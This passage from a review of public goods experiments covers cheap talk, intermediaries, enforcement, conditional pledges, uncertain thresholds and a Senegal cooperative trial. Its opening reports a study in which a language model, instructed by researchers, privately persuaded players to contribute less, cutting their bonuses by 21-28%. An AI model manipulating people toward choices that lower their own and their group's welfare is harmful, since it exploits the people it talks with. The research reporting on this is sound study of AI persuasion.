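In most treatments, players first pledged an amount, then faced an attempt to influence them, and then made a final decision. Some saw a fixed message that encouraged high contributions. Others spent at least 30 seconds chatting privately with a language model instructed to persuade them to give more or, in other groups, less. In half of the groups with an AI adviser, the model tailored its arguments to how cooperative or individualistic each player had seemed in a questionnaire. Control groups only chose an amount.

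| | Rounds in which the group met the threshold, out of five | Average contribution | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| AI encouraging contributions | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Same, tailored to the player | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| AI encouraging selfishness | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| Same, tailored to the player | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

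The cooperative advisers significantly raised contributions and success in the first round, but their effect then faded. The selfish advisers had a larger effect that lasted throughout the game. Their advice also left recipients with bonuses 21% to 28% lower than in the control groups.

Møller and colleagues conclude that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than cooperation. The comparison is not quite even, because the cooperative advisers typically suggested giving one token more, while the selfish ones suggested giving two or three fewer. For each token of change the advisers suggested, average contributions moved by roughly a third of a token in both directions. The cooperative advisers also had less room to raise contributions usefully, because players without an adviser already gave slightly more than six tokens on average, and any contribution beyond the threshold is wasted.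 These differences do not explain why only the selfish effect lasted.

The advisers may have done damage partly because each one advised a single player privately. One player had given eight tokens when the group collected 31, and reasoned that giving seven would be safe. That is correct if nobody else gives less. But when five advisers encourage five players to cut back, the group loses at least five tokens and misses the threshold. Each adviser had its own player's pledge and record but not the other four players' pledges, so the advisers could not have told one player to save a token and the others to hold steady, as a mediator could.

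Møller and colleagues note that several earlier studies of AI assistants in such games found little or no effect, and suggest that those assistants mostly supplied information instead of trying to persuade. Their experiment had no human advisers, so it leaves open whether a person with the same arguments would have done better. It also leaves open whether the cooperative effect would have lasted longer if all five players had received a single recommendation in public.

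## Does it help to give the third party money or enforcement power?

Even a persuasive recommendation leaves members free to keep their money and unsure whether the others will follow. A third party with more power can hold the group's money, fine people who give too little, or carry out pledges so that nobody can go back on them. These powers can help members settle on one plan and can also change what a selfish member gains by holding back. Members who want to contribute may need only a plan, but selfish players in a linear public goods game will keep their money however clear the plan is.

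### Pooling money when several projects compete

Donors often have several good causes to choose from, and they waste money if they back different ones. Charities such as United Way try to prevent this by acting as intermediaries that collect the contributions and decide where they go.

Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani (2019), in *Delegation and Coordination with Multiple Threshold Public Goods*, tested intermediaries with 432 participants in Milan. Groups of four stayed together for 12 rounds. Each round, every member received 55 tokens, which they could keep for 2 points each or put into any of 12 public goods. Each good needed 132 tokens, so a group could fund only one. If a good reached 132, every member earned a point for each token in it, plus a bonus of 30 points for four of the goods and 20 for the other eight. If it fell short, members lost what they had put in. The four goods with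 the larger bonus changed every four rounds.

If all four members put 33 tokens into the same better good, each earns 206 points, compared with 110 if nobody gives. But if each picks one of the four better goods at random, the chance that they all pick the same one is 1 in 64.

In two treatments, the computer picked a member at random each round as the intermediary. The other three could send this person tokens, and everyone saw the total sent before deciding how much to put into the goods directly. The intermediary could keep the tokens in one treatment, but in the other a "destination rule" required the intermediary to put all of them into public goods.

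The rule makes it profitable for the intermediary to fund a good. Suppose the other three players send 33 tokens each, so that the intermediary holds 154. Without the rule, the intermediary earns 206 points by funding a good and 308 by keeping everything. With the rule, the 99 tokens from the other players must go into the goods, where they are wasted unless somebody adds 33 more. The intermediary then earns 206 points by adding the 33 tokens and 110 by refusing.

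| | No intermediary | Intermediary may keep the money | Intermediary must pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that funded a good, 12 goods to choose from | 39% | 30% | 66% |
| Same, rounds in which the better goods had just changed | 2% | 26% | 61% |
| Same, only one good available | 54% | 36% | 64% |
| Average contribution, 12 goods | 24.5 | 16.7 | 30.0 |
| Average earnings, 12 goods | 133 | 128 | 162 |

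The intermediary who had to pass the money on mainly improved coordination. Contributions were not significantly higher than without an intermediary, but groups wasted less on goods that failed. The advantage was greatest when the better goods had just changed and members had no past choices to follow. By the last round, groups without an intermediary did about as well (50% success against 44%), because members had learned from each other's contributions which good to back.

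The intermediary raised success by 27 percentage points when there were 12 goods and by about 10 points when there was only one, though the smaller gain could easily be chance. The difference of about 17 points is a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from choosing a good together. Seeing how much money the intermediary had already collected may account for some of the other 10 points.

The destination rule raised the average total sent from 48 tokens to 85, although it changed only what the intermediary could do with the money. Donors could still free-ride by sending nothing and hoping that the others would pay.

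Without the rule, 37% of intermediaries kept some of the money they received, and most of these kept all of it. Groups contributed less each time this happened. It is less certain that these intermediaries did harm than that the rule helped. Contributions were significantly lower than without an intermediary, but the fall in the success rate from 39% to 30% could be due to chance, as could the small fall in earnings. With one good, the success rate fell further, from 54% to 36%, and this fall was closer to statistical significance. The poor results are still surprising, because members could have ignored the intermediary and funded a good directly.

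The role was also reassigned at random every round, so an intermediary who took the money had little personal reputation to lose. A charity that needs the same donors next year has more reason to handle their money honestly.

### Discretion and overhead costs

Few charities can promise to pass on all the money they receive. *Coordinating Donations via an Intermediary* (Abraham, Corazzini and colleagues, 2023) used the same 12-good game, played online by 320 participants recruited through a laboratory in Brno. The intermediary had to pass on none, 20% or 80% of what the others sent.

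In theory, an intermediary has an incentive to fund a good under the 80% rule but not under the 20% rule. An intermediary needs 77 tokens from the others to complete a good alone. With exactly 77, funding one of the better goods earns 162 points, while keeping as many tokens as possible earns 233 under the 20% rule and 141 under the 80% rule. The break-even point is about 66%.

In half of the treatments, the intermediary also paid an overhead cost of 20, 35 or 50 points, which everyone knew about in advance. The intermediary owed it whether or not the group funded a good, so it should not have affected anybody's decisions. These are the shares of rounds in which groups funded a good:

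| Share the intermediary had to pass on | No overhead cost | With overhead cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 17% |
| 20% | 31% | 33% |
| 80% | 81% | 28% |

Without the overhead cost, groups behaved much as the theory predicts. The 20% rule might have signaled what intermediaries ought to do, but it made no clear difference.

The overhead cost eliminated the benefit of the 80% rule. Donors sent less from the first round, an average of 26.5 tokens each compared with 35.8 without the cost. Their caution was unwarranted, since intermediaries who received enough money to fund a good contributed about as much with the cost as without it. When Abraham and colleagues cut the cost to a fifth of the original, groups did only slightly better, though this test had just eight groups.

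Abraham and colleagues think that the cost made donors trust the intermediary less. The cost left the intermediary poorer than everyone else, so donors may have expected the intermediary to keep some of the donated money to make up the loss. That cannot be the full explanation, because the cost did similar damage in a further test in which the intermediary had to pass on everything. Donors may also have doubted that a poorer intermediary would add their own tokens, which a group needs when the donors send less than 132. Either way, the damage came from what people expected of each other, since the cost did not change what anyone would gain by contributing.

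Abraham and colleagues suggest that charities should tell donors their gifts will not pay for costs already incurred. They did not test such a message, and under the rule that passed on everything, donors already knew that their tokens could not cover the cost.

### Electing someone to decide for everyone

An intermediary can spend only what donors choose to send. *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods* (Hamman, Weber and Woon, 2011) tested a third party with more power. Groups of nine played a linear public goods game and elected one member to decide how much all nine would contribute. The winner served for three rounds before the next election.

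This removes both free-riding and uncertainty among ordinary members, because only the allocator makes decisions. The remaining danger is that the allocator will free-ride. In the five-player game from the first section, where each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every member, an allocator could make the other four contribute everything and gain 0.6 for each unit the allocator kept.

Most groups still ended up contributing everything. Hamman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the voters, who chose generous leaders and replaced those who did not set full contributions. In some groups, however, a bare majority made the others pay and kept their own money. Groups found it harder to agree to have a leader than to choose one. In a second experiment, members could decide whether to hand over their authority, and they did so only when they could talk first.

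### Delegates who still have to coordinate with each other

Electing representatives is less effective when there are several of them. *Delegation in the provision of global public goods* (2014) reports an experiment in which several groups each elected a delegate to set its members' contributions to a good shared by all the groups. The delegates treated their own members equally, partly because they wanted to be re-elected, but the outcome was still inefficient. Each delegate controlled only one group's money, so nobody could set a common contribution level for all the groups.

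Pressure from voters can make this worse. In *Delegation and Public Pressure in a Threshold Public Goods Game* (İriş, Lee and Tavoni, 2019), students in Korea played a threshold game with four decision-makers. Each had 120 laboratory dollars, and together they had to contribute 240, or an uncertain amount that averaged 240. If they fell short, they had a 55%, 75% or 95% chance, depending on the round, of losing 90% of what they had kept.

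In one treatment, the four decision-makers represented only themselves. In the other two, each was the elected delegate of a team of three and shared the earnings equally with their teammates. Some delegates decided alone in a separate room. Others sat in front of their teammates, who each sent a nonbinding note suggesting how much to contribute.

Delegates who decided alone contributed about 17 dollars less per group than people who represented only themselves, a difference that could be due to chance. Delegates who had their teammates behind them contributed about 51 dollars less, which is more than a fifth of the threshold.

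The delegates seem to have listened mainly to the more cautious teammate. Their contribution was closer to the lower of the two suggestions in 55% of decisions and closer to the higher one in 21%. At least one teammate suggested giving nothing in 93 of the 192 decisions, and the delegate gave nothing in 63 of those. Giving nothing was a sensible choice in some rounds, which could have influenced both the suggestions and the delegates' decisions. But the link with the lower suggestion remained after İriş and colleagues controlled for differences between rounds and between delegates.

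Teammates whose suggestions reached their delegates were no more cautious than those whose suggestions did not, so the difference came from how delegates responded. İriş and colleagues suggest that delegates feared regret if they ignored advice to hold back and then lost the money. A delegate might also have guessed that the other three were receiving similar advice, so the group would fall short. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the notes from that of having teammates in the room, because both changed at once.

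As in the experiment with overhead costs, the incentive to contribute had not changed. Each delegate wanted the same outcome as their teammates, but the pressure made delegates less willing to rely on each other.

### A hired gun who fines the lowest contributor

An enforcer can change the payoffs directly without fining everyone who falls short. In *The Hired Gun Mechanism*, Andreoni and Gee (2011) note that small organisations often leave enforcement to one person, such as a team captain or a building superintendent. Their "hired gun" punishes only the member who complied least, and just enough that this person would have been better off as the second-lowest. Members therefore try to give slightly more than the lowest contributor, until everyone gives what the group expects.

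In *Gunning for efficiency with third party enforcement in threshold public goods*, Andreoni and Gee (2014) applied the idea to threshold games, where a group has to agree on how to divide the cost as well as discourage free-riding. They compared a version that removes only the inefficient equilibria with a stronger one that leaves a single equilibrium.

Alberti and Cartwright's game can illustrate the difference. Its five members have 55 tokens each and must contribute 125 in total to get a good worth 50 tokens to each of them. If they fall short, their contributions are refunded. Suppose the hired gun fines the lowest contributor 2 tokens plus the gap between their contribution and the next-lowest, and fines members who tie for lowest 2 tokens each.

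In the weaker version, enforcement applies only when the group gives less than 125 in total. If nobody gives anything, all five members pay a fine of 2. A member who instead offers one token gets it back and avoids the fine, so everyone giving nothing is no longer an equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out every other total below 125.

But the gun fines nobody in a group that reaches 125, however its members divide the cost. If Ana gives 15, Ben gives 35 and the other three give 25 each, the group gets the good. Ana earns 90 and Ben earns 70, and neither gains by changing only their own contribution. Millions of other divisions would also work, so members still have to guess which one the others have in mind.

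In the stronger version, the gun fines the lowest contributor whenever that person gives less than 25, even if the group gets the good. Ana now pays a fine of 12 and ends up with 78, whereas giving 25 would have left her with 80. Once she gives 25, Ben has no reason to give more than 25. The only remaining equilibrium is for everyone to give 25, and then nobody pays a fine.

Andreoni and Gee tested the two kinds of enforcement. The weaker one brought a modest improvement that could be due to chance. With the stronger one, every participant had settled on the chosen outcome after one round.

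This suggests that coordination accounts for most of the gain. Players in a threshold game already have a reason to avoid failure, so a penalty for failure adds little unless it also specifies how much each should pay. A suggested division without a penalty does not seem to be enough, since the success rate never exceeded 60% with Croson and Marks's recommendations. The comparison does not fully separate coordination from enforcement, because the stronger version also punishes members for giving less than their share even when others make up the difference, which removes the temptation to hope that someone like Ben will overpay.

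Andreoni and Gee list what a group needs to use the mechanism: a plan for providing the good, a way to measure contributions, the power to fine members, and an agreed standard for what each should contribute. The standard may be the hardest to get. The five members could agree on equal sums or on equal shares of their income, for example, and using the mechanism to enforce either one would settle a question that the members might have wanted to debate first.

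### Carrying out conditional pledges

People who promise "I will give if you do" normally have to trust each other to follow through. They would not need that trust if a third party held the promises and carried them out only when everyone had made one. Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues (2022) call this third party a mediator in *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods*. Unlike the mediators in the earlier sections, it makes the contributions on the members' behalf.

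Their linear game had the same payoffs as Koessler and colleagues', with groups of four, 20 points each and a return of 0.4. Members decided whether to consent to an agreement under which all four would contribute everything, and also chose a fallback contribution. If all four consented, the agreement took effect and each earned 32. If anyone refused, all four contributed their fallback amounts.

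The safest choice is to consent and set the fallback to zero. If the other three have done the same, refusing earns 20 and consenting earns 32. A member who refuses cannot free-ride, as they could in an ordinary linear game, because the others then fall back to giving nothing.

Generous fallbacks weaken this incentive. If the other three members consent and their fallbacks total *F*, a member who refuses and gives nothing earns 20 + 0.4*F*. This exceeds 32 when *F* is above 30, an average of more than 10 points each. A member who wants the agreement to succeed therefore does better by threatening to give nothing if it fails.

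Gürdal and colleagues show that when each point returns more than 1/*n* to each of the *n* members, no subgroup can make all of its members better off by leaving the agreement. They call this a strong equilibrium, following Monderer and Tennenholtz. Here the return is 0.4, which is above the 1/*n* threshold of 0.25. If three members left and still gave everything while the fourth gave nothing, the three would earn only 24 each.

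An agreement to contribute half is weaker. Each member earns 26 points, which still beats the 20 they would earn if everyone gave nothing. But all four would earn more by dropping the agreement and contributing everything, so it is not a strong equilibrium. Fallback contributions also have to be lower, because a member gains by refusing if the other three's fallbacks average more than 5 points.

Gürdal and colleagues tested both agreements with 96 students in Istanbul, who played ten rounds in fixed groups. The last two rows of the table follow from the average earnings they report.

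| | Agreement to give all 20 | Agreement to give 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Members who consented | 93% | 81% |
| Rounds in which the group reached agreement | 78% | 47% |
| Average contribution without agreement | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| Average contribution in all rounds | 16.2 | 8.0 |

In the first round of each treatment, 83% of members consented and 5 of the 12 groups reached agreement. Groups that could agree on full contributions soon learned to do so, and at least 9 of the 12 reached agreement in every round from the third on. In the other treatment, members who refused chose higher fallback contributions than those who consented (9.2 points on average against 3.9). Gürdal and colleagues think some who refused were trying to show that the group could do better than 10 points each. The attempt failed, and their contributions fell towards the end.

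The gain from a full agreement seems to come almost entirely from changed incentives. Groups had the same members and the same information whether or not they reached agreement, but without it they contributed only 3 points each. Members still had to coordinate, because one member's consent has no effect if another refuses. But a member who consents with a fallback of zero loses nothing if someone refuses, so members did not have to trust each other before trying it.

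Every treatment included an agreement, so the experiment does not measure how much either agreement raised contributions. Koessler and colleagues' no-communication treatment offers a rough comparison, with groups averaging 8.4 points per member in their first ten rounds. Compared with that average, the half agreement did not raise contributions and the full agreement about doubled them. Koessler and colleagues' chat groups averaged 18.8 points, more than the full-agreement groups, but they had already played ten rounds before they talked.

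The requirement that everyone consent explains much of the difference between the two agreements. If four members decide independently, a 93% consent rate produces agreement about three-quarters of the time and an 81% rate about two-fifths of the time, which is close to what happened. A 20-member group with the same 93% consent rate would reach agreement less than a quarter of the time.

Gürdal and colleagues describe a more flexible scheme by Reischmann and Oechssler, in which each member chooses a number *k* and says "I will contribute if at least *k* of us do." The scheme raised contributions in an experiment compared with an ordinary public goods game. In a group of five where each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every member, three members can gain by contributing together even if the other two refuse, since each of the three gets back 1.2 for every unit they give. The two who refuse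 earn even more, so the group again has to settle who contributes and who keeps their money.

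## Does talk still help when the threshold or value is uncertain?

The plans described so far, from naming two payers to fining the lowest contributor, assume that members know how much the group needs, but often they do not. Engineers cannot say exactly how high a flood wall must be, and climate scientists cannot say exactly how much warming would destroy an ice sheet. Members of such groups are uncertain about the good as well as about each other, and they can agree on who will pay without knowing how much is enough.

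### How doubt about the good turns coordination into free-riding

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla still value the good at 10 each and still pay 4 each, but the number of payers needed is equally likely to be one, two or three. Ana's payment changes the outcome only if the number needed is one more than the number of others who pay. The chance of that is one in three whatever Ben and Carla do, so paying 4 raises her expected benefit by only 3.33, and she keeps her money. The others reason the same way, so nobody pays, although each payment of 4 would raise the group's expected benefit by 10 and each person would earn 6 if everyone paid.

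On average the group still needs two payers, but the game now works like a linear public goods game. If the players are selfish, promises cannot get them to pay, because Ana would lose money by paying even if she trusted the other two completely.

Milder uncertainty about the threshold does less harm. If there is an 80% chance that the group needs two payers and a 20% chance that it needs three, an agreement that Ana and Ben will pay is still an equilibrium, since each payment has an expected value of 8 to the person who makes it. But Ana should now pay only if she is at least 50% sure that Ben will, compared with 40% when she knows that two payments are enough.

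### Known odds and unknown odds

Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, tested the effect of an uncertain threshold with 180 students in Magdeburg. Groups of six played ten rounds. Each member started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account each round. If the group's total was below the threshold after the last round, every member lost 90% of their remaining money. Before the first and sixth rounds, members could make non-binding proposals for the group's total.

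Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others faced risk, meaning they knew the odds but not the outcome. Their threshold was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from zero to €240. The remaining groups faced ambiguity, meaning they did not know the odds either. One participant had distributed 52 balls over the 13 possible thresholds however they liked, without knowing the purpose, and a ball drawn later decided the threshold.

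| | Known threshold | Known odds | Unknown odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups whose total reached €120 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Groups whose total reached €100 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average group total | €121 | €101 | €83 |
| Lowest and highest group total | €120 and €126 | €58 and €122 | €26 and €118 |
| Average first proposal | €122 | €124 | €123 |
| Members who said they gave less than planned because others gave little | 3% | 25% | 40% |

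A total of €120 is a demanding standard for groups that knew only the odds. Dannenberg and colleagues calculate that such a group does best by giving €100, which is enough 46% of the time, and that selfish members would give at most €40 in total. The average group gave close to the best total, and the losses came from variation between groups, some of which gave far too little. Under ambiguity, totals were lower and varied more. An earlier draft, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, covered 300 people and more kinds of uncertainty, and reached the same broad conclusion.

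The proposals were of little use under ambiguity, where groups did not know the odds. They averaged about €120 in every treatment, and under ambiguity they did not correlate significantly with later contributions. First-round contributions were a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.72 under risk and 0.78 under ambiguity. Under ambiguity, the group that ended with €118 had contributed €14 in the first round, and the group that ended with €26 had contributed €6. Groups that knew the threshold could recover from a slow start because they could see how much was missing.

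Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that early contributions helped groups cope with uncertainty, because giving money is a more credible signal than naming a target. That is plausible, but the experiment did not assign groups to contribute more early on. Under uncertainty, each extra euro contributed in the first round was associated with about €5.70 more over the next nine rounds. If members had just repeated their first choice, the difference would have been €9, so the pattern could also arise because some groups had more generous members from the start.

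Members can also signal their intentions by seeking information about the good. *You Know, So I Know!* (Stangenberg and Xu, 2025) studied pairs who could not talk, in a game whose threshold was equally likely to be low or high. They provided the good 27% of the time. Success rose to 39% when each player could privately buy a clue that was right 90% of the time, and to 50% when players could also see whether their partner had bought one. Players never saw their partner's clue, so the second gain came from knowing that the partner had bought one.

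### Pledges in a climate negotiation

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let group members communicate more. The 400 participants, also in Magdeburg, played in groups of ten. Each member could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip returned 5 cents to each member. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, each member proposed a group total and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

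When the threshold is 150 chips, it is an equilibrium for each member to buy 15, because those chips cost a member €6 and withholding them would cost that member the €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, buying another €1 chip raises the chance of success by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the 5-cent return, while the whole group gains €2. The group therefore does best if everyone buys all 20 chips, but a selfish member buys none.

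In a further treatment, players knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which was between €10 and €20. In another, they knew neither.

| | Everything known | Loss uncertain | Threshold uncertain | Both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that avoided the loss | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average total proposed | 152 | 149 | 166 | 167 |
| Average total pledged | 147 | 144 | 158 | 155 |
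| Average total contributed | 151 | 156 | 77 | 80 |
| Members who gave less than they pledged | 2% | 2% | 82% | 75% |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, because even the smallest possible loss was more than the cost of preventing it. When the threshold was uncertain, members used their pledges as bargaining tools. They proposed and pledged more than the groups that knew the threshold, then gave about half as much. Only about a third proposed 200, the best total for the group, and questionnaire answers suggest that people thought a lower figure would be more believable and so raise more money. Members still gave more than selfish players would, and the most common contribution was exactly the ten cheap chips.

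Even with a known threshold, two groups failed, each because a single member gave far less than they had pledged.

How much uncertainty a group can tolerate depends on the price of contributing. At the prices in the 2012 experiment, an expensive chip pays for itself only if the range of possible thresholds is less than about 16 chips wide. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed when uncertainty was below a dividing line of this kind and fail when it was above, and their laboratory results supported the prediction. Groups still cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold, according to the review in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

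### When the lowest contribution decides

In all these games, one member can make up for another's low contribution. Weakest-link goods instead depend on the smallest contribution. If each household maintains its own stretch of a flood wall, for example, the water comes in at the weakest stretch. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) compared the two kinds of goods with 580 students in Vienna.

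The game closely resembled Barrett and Dannenberg's, with groups of ten, 20 tokens each and a €15 loss for missing the threshold. In the sum version, the group needed 150 tokens in total, or an unknown number between 100 and 200 when the threshold was uncertain. In the weakest-link version, every member had to give at least 15 tokens, or an unknown number between 10 and 20. Participants first played one round without messages. They then played another in a new group, after each member had announced a pledge and proposed a group total. They learned nothing about the first round before playing the second.

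This experiment could show what the messages added, unlike earlier ones, which had let every group communicate. The figures are the average probabilities that a group's contributions would meet the threshold.

| | Without messages | With pledges and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, known threshold | 30% | 60% |
| Sum, uncertain threshold | 37% | 50% |
| Weakest link, known threshold | 30% | 90% |
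| Weakest link, uncertain threshold | 2% | 15% |

Messages helped in every case, but less when the threshold was uncertain. Because the round without messages always came first, practice might explain some of the gain. Carlsson and colleagues think this is unlikely because players had no results to learn from and contributions in such games usually fall with repetition.

In theory, weakest-link groups should cope well with an unknown threshold. If everybody else gives 18 tokens, a member who gives 17 saves 50 cents but lowers the chance of success by about nine percentage points, which is worth €1.36. Any common contribution from 10 to 20 tokens is therefore an equilibrium. But because the threshold is unknown, members no longer know which number the others have in mind.

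Average contributions did not fall, but a few people gave very little. When the threshold was known, 99% of members gave at least 15 tokens, but when it was uncertain, 5% gave nothing. At that rate, about 40% of groups of ten would include someone who gave nothing, and 40% of the groups had no chance of success. Uncertainty over even a narrow range of 14 to 16 tokens cut the average chance of success from 90% to 46%.

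The sum results contradict Barrett and Dannenberg's. In Vienna, uncertainty did not significantly lower contributions or the chance of success. With a narrow range of 140 to 160 tokens, the average chance of success was 74%, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's groups had no chance. Carlsson and colleagues point to the pledges, which their participants largely kept and the earlier participants broke. They suggest that the five practice rounds in the earlier experiments may have taught players not to trust pledges.

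An expensive token also cost 50 cents in Vienna but €1 in the 2012 Magdeburg experiment. With the narrow range, one more token was worth about 76 cents to the person who gave it, so everybody giving 16 was an equilibrium at 50 cents but would not have been at €1. With the wide range, giving was unprofitable in both studies, but withholding an expensive token gained a member about 30 cents in Vienna and 80 cents in Magdeburg. The lower price may have made pledges easier to keep in Vienna, but nobody has varied the price and the practice rounds separately, so the cause of the disagreement is still open.

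### Private clues about the value

Sometimes members know what a good costs but not what it is worth, and each has different evidence about its value. In the main version of Cox and Stoddard's experiment, groups of three stayed together for ten rounds, and each member could keep a token or contribute it. A contributed token returned either 1.1 or nothing to every member, with equal probability. Each member received a private clue, "High" or "Low", that was right 80% of the time, and then sent the others a one-word report of it.

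Honest reports are valuable here because they can make contributing profitable even for selfish members. A member with one High clue expects a contributed token to return 0.88, so a selfish member keeps it. Three High clues raise the expected return to 1.08. But, as described earlier, members with a Low clue have a motive to exaggerate, so in theory everybody reports High and ignores what others report.

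Members reported High clues truthfully 98% of the time and Low clues 89% of the time. Of the people who could send messages, 78% were honest in all ten rounds. About five in six decisions followed the majority of the three clues, including the member's own. People with a Low clue often contributed when both of the others reported High.

If the others are honest and follow the majority, lying about a Low clue gains a member about 14% of the value of a token. The two changes that made people lie more raised this gain to 26% (when the possible returns were 0.3 and 0.8) and 28% (when the clues were right only 70% of the time). Trust also declined in these harder versions, and contributions fell over the rounds even when most clues were favourable. Members were less willing to contribute after someone in their group had reported High, heard at most one Low report, and still kept the token, although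 this effect was not significant when the clues were less accurate.

### Do larger groups lie more?

Cox and colleagues gave groups of 3, 7 and 21 people clues that were right 70% of the time. They expected the most lying in groups of seven, where a lie can sway several people and still has a good chance of tipping the majority. Instead, honesty about Low clues declined slightly as group size increased. It was nearly the same across sizes at the start, then fell over the rounds in groups of 7 and 21. Cox and colleagues suggest that people notice how many others they might sway more readily than how rarely one message decides the outcome.

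Communication still improved decisions at every size. Its value shows most clearly when a member's own clue was wrong:

| Share of members who contributed | Groups of 3 | Groups of 7 | Groups of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low clue, return really high: no messages | 18% | 19% | 23% |
| Same, with messages | 51% | 66% | 68% |
| High clue, return really low: no messages | 73% | 78% | 70% |
| Same, with messages | 51% | 40% | 36% |

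Most of the improvement came between three and seven members, and a rough calculation suggests why the largest groups did not do even better. If all 21 members reported honestly, the majority would be wrong only about 3% of the time. But if a quarter of those with Low clues report High, nearly half of the reports are High even when the return is low, and the majority is then wrong almost 40% of the time.

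The reports still contain most of the information, because about three-quarters of them are High when the return is high. Members who required at least 13 High reports out of 21, instead of 11, would be wrong less than 10% of the time on average. A large group can therefore tolerate a lot of exaggeration if its members know roughly how much to expect.

### Claims about the good and promises about oneself

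People seem less bound by what they say about a public good than by what they say about their own behaviour. In *Lying about what you know or about what you do?*, Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2011) studied pairs in which only one player knew whether the return on contributing was low, intermediate or high. The intermediate return is the interesting case because the pair does best if both contribute, but each player gains by keeping their money.

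Informed players who could describe the return kept their money 86% of the time in that case, and most of them lied about the return. Those who could say "I contribute" or "I do not contribute" kept their money 67% of the time. In another treatment, players chose first and then reported their choice, and they kept their money 83% of the time. The payoffs were the same in all treatments, so wording the message as a promise seems to explain the lower rate.

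Uninformed players contributed 39% of the time without messages, 61% after hearing that the return was high, and 88% after seeing the informed player contribute first. As with the early contributions in Magdeburg, a member who knows that a project is worthwhile may persuade others better by contributing first than by saying so.

### Why people may ignore a well-meaning expert

In the experiments with private clues, people who exaggerate hope to gain at the others' expense. Colo and Pommey (2026), in *Communication Failure*, argue that an expert who wants only what is best for everyone can also be disbelieved. Their paper is purely theoretical, with climate change as its main application.

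In the model, *n* people each choose how much to do of something that benefits themselves but harms everybody, such as emitting greenhouse gases. Cutting back is in effect a contribution to a public good. Only the expert knows how severe the harm is. The expert wants to maximize the *n* people's total welfare and sends a public message that nobody can check.

Each person weighs only the harm to themselves, while the expert counts the harm to all *n*. The expert would therefore like people to behave as if the harm to each of them were *n* times as severe as it is. People know this, so they wonder whether a warning is accurate or exaggerated for their own good.

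Suppose the severity is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10. Without a message, people act on the average, 5.5. In a group of six, the expert wants them to act as if the severity were six times its true value, which is always at least 6. The expert therefore always prefers more alarm and would send the most alarming message whatever the truth, so people learn nothing from it. A warning is believable only if the expert would sometimes want to reassure people instead.

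Colo and Pommey prove, under mild assumptions, that when *n* people contribute to a harm, no message can be informative if the expected severity is no more than *n* times the lowest possible severity. Warnings therefore fail when many people contribute to the harm, when people expect it to be modest, or when the range of possible severities is narrow. With ten or more people in this example, communication fails whatever they believed beforehand. It may also fail in smaller groups, because the condition is sufficient for failure but not necessary. Where some information gets through, the expert becomes less able to convey differences between severe cases as the group grows.

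The expert's credibility also depends on whose side they take. In a version where some people suffer more from the harm than others, an expert who sides with the most exposed can be credible wherever an impartial one can, and an impartial expert can be credible wherever one who sides with the least exposed can.

In Colo and Pommey's account, the audience would ignore even an honest expert, because it cannot tell an honest warning from an exaggerated one. They do not suggest that scientists lie. But their model assumes the expert has no reluctance to lie, and similar reasoning predicted that the reports in Cox and Stoddard's groups would be worthless, when people mostly told the truth and believed each other. The theorem identifies a reason for distrust but does not measure how strong it is. It also covers only claims that the public cannot verify, so an expert who could let people check the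 evidence would not face this problem.

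## What happens outside the laboratory?

Most groundnut farmers in Senegal believe they would get a better price by selling together. They seldom do, because the better price depends on how much their neighbours bring, which they cannot know when a trader arrives with cash. Aflagah, Bernard and Viceisza (2019), in *Cheap Talk and Coordination in the Lab and in the Field*, studied this problem with games and real harvests. In an earlier survey they draw on, only 11 of 27 cooperatives had sold anything jointly in 2011, and 67% of members expected others in their group to sell to a trader instead.

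A farmer who sells to the trader gets no share of the cooperative's price, so joint selling is not strictly a public good. Farmers cannot free-ride, and they gain nothing by promising to sell through the cooperative and then going to the trader. That makes joint selling an easier setting for cheap talk than a public goods game. It resembles the Manchester stag hunt in which misleading the other player brought no benefit.

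### Announcing what everyone plans to sell

Randomly chosen members of 28 cooperatives first played a threshold game in groups of 10 or 20. Each player had six chips and earned 2,000 West African francs (about $4) for every chip they kept. A chip sent to the group was worth 3,000 francs (2,500 in some rounds) if the group sent enough chips in total, and 500 if it did not. In the 3,000-franc rounds, sending a chip paid off on average if the player was at least 60% sure the group would reach the threshold. In half the sessions, players first told the experimenter privately how many chips they planned to send, and the experimenter wrote all the plans on a board in random order.

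Six months later, after the 2013 harvest, the researchers ran a randomised trial with 79 cooperatives. Enumerators asked every member how much of their crop they planned to sell through the group, then held a meeting in each village. In 17 cooperatives they announced nothing about the plans. In 21 they announced the total, and in 20 they also announced how many members planned to sell each amount. In the remaining 21 they gave separate figures for leaders and ordinary members. The enumerators never gave names, so in effect they acted as mediators, receiving private messages and publishing a summary.

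| | Cooperatives that heard nothing | Change where members heard the plans |
|---|---|---|
| Sold through the group per farmer, survey | 40 kg | +121 kg |
| Same, cooperatives' own records | 124 kg | +129 kg (could be chance) |
| Farmers who sold anything through the group, survey | 13% | +7 points (could be chance) |
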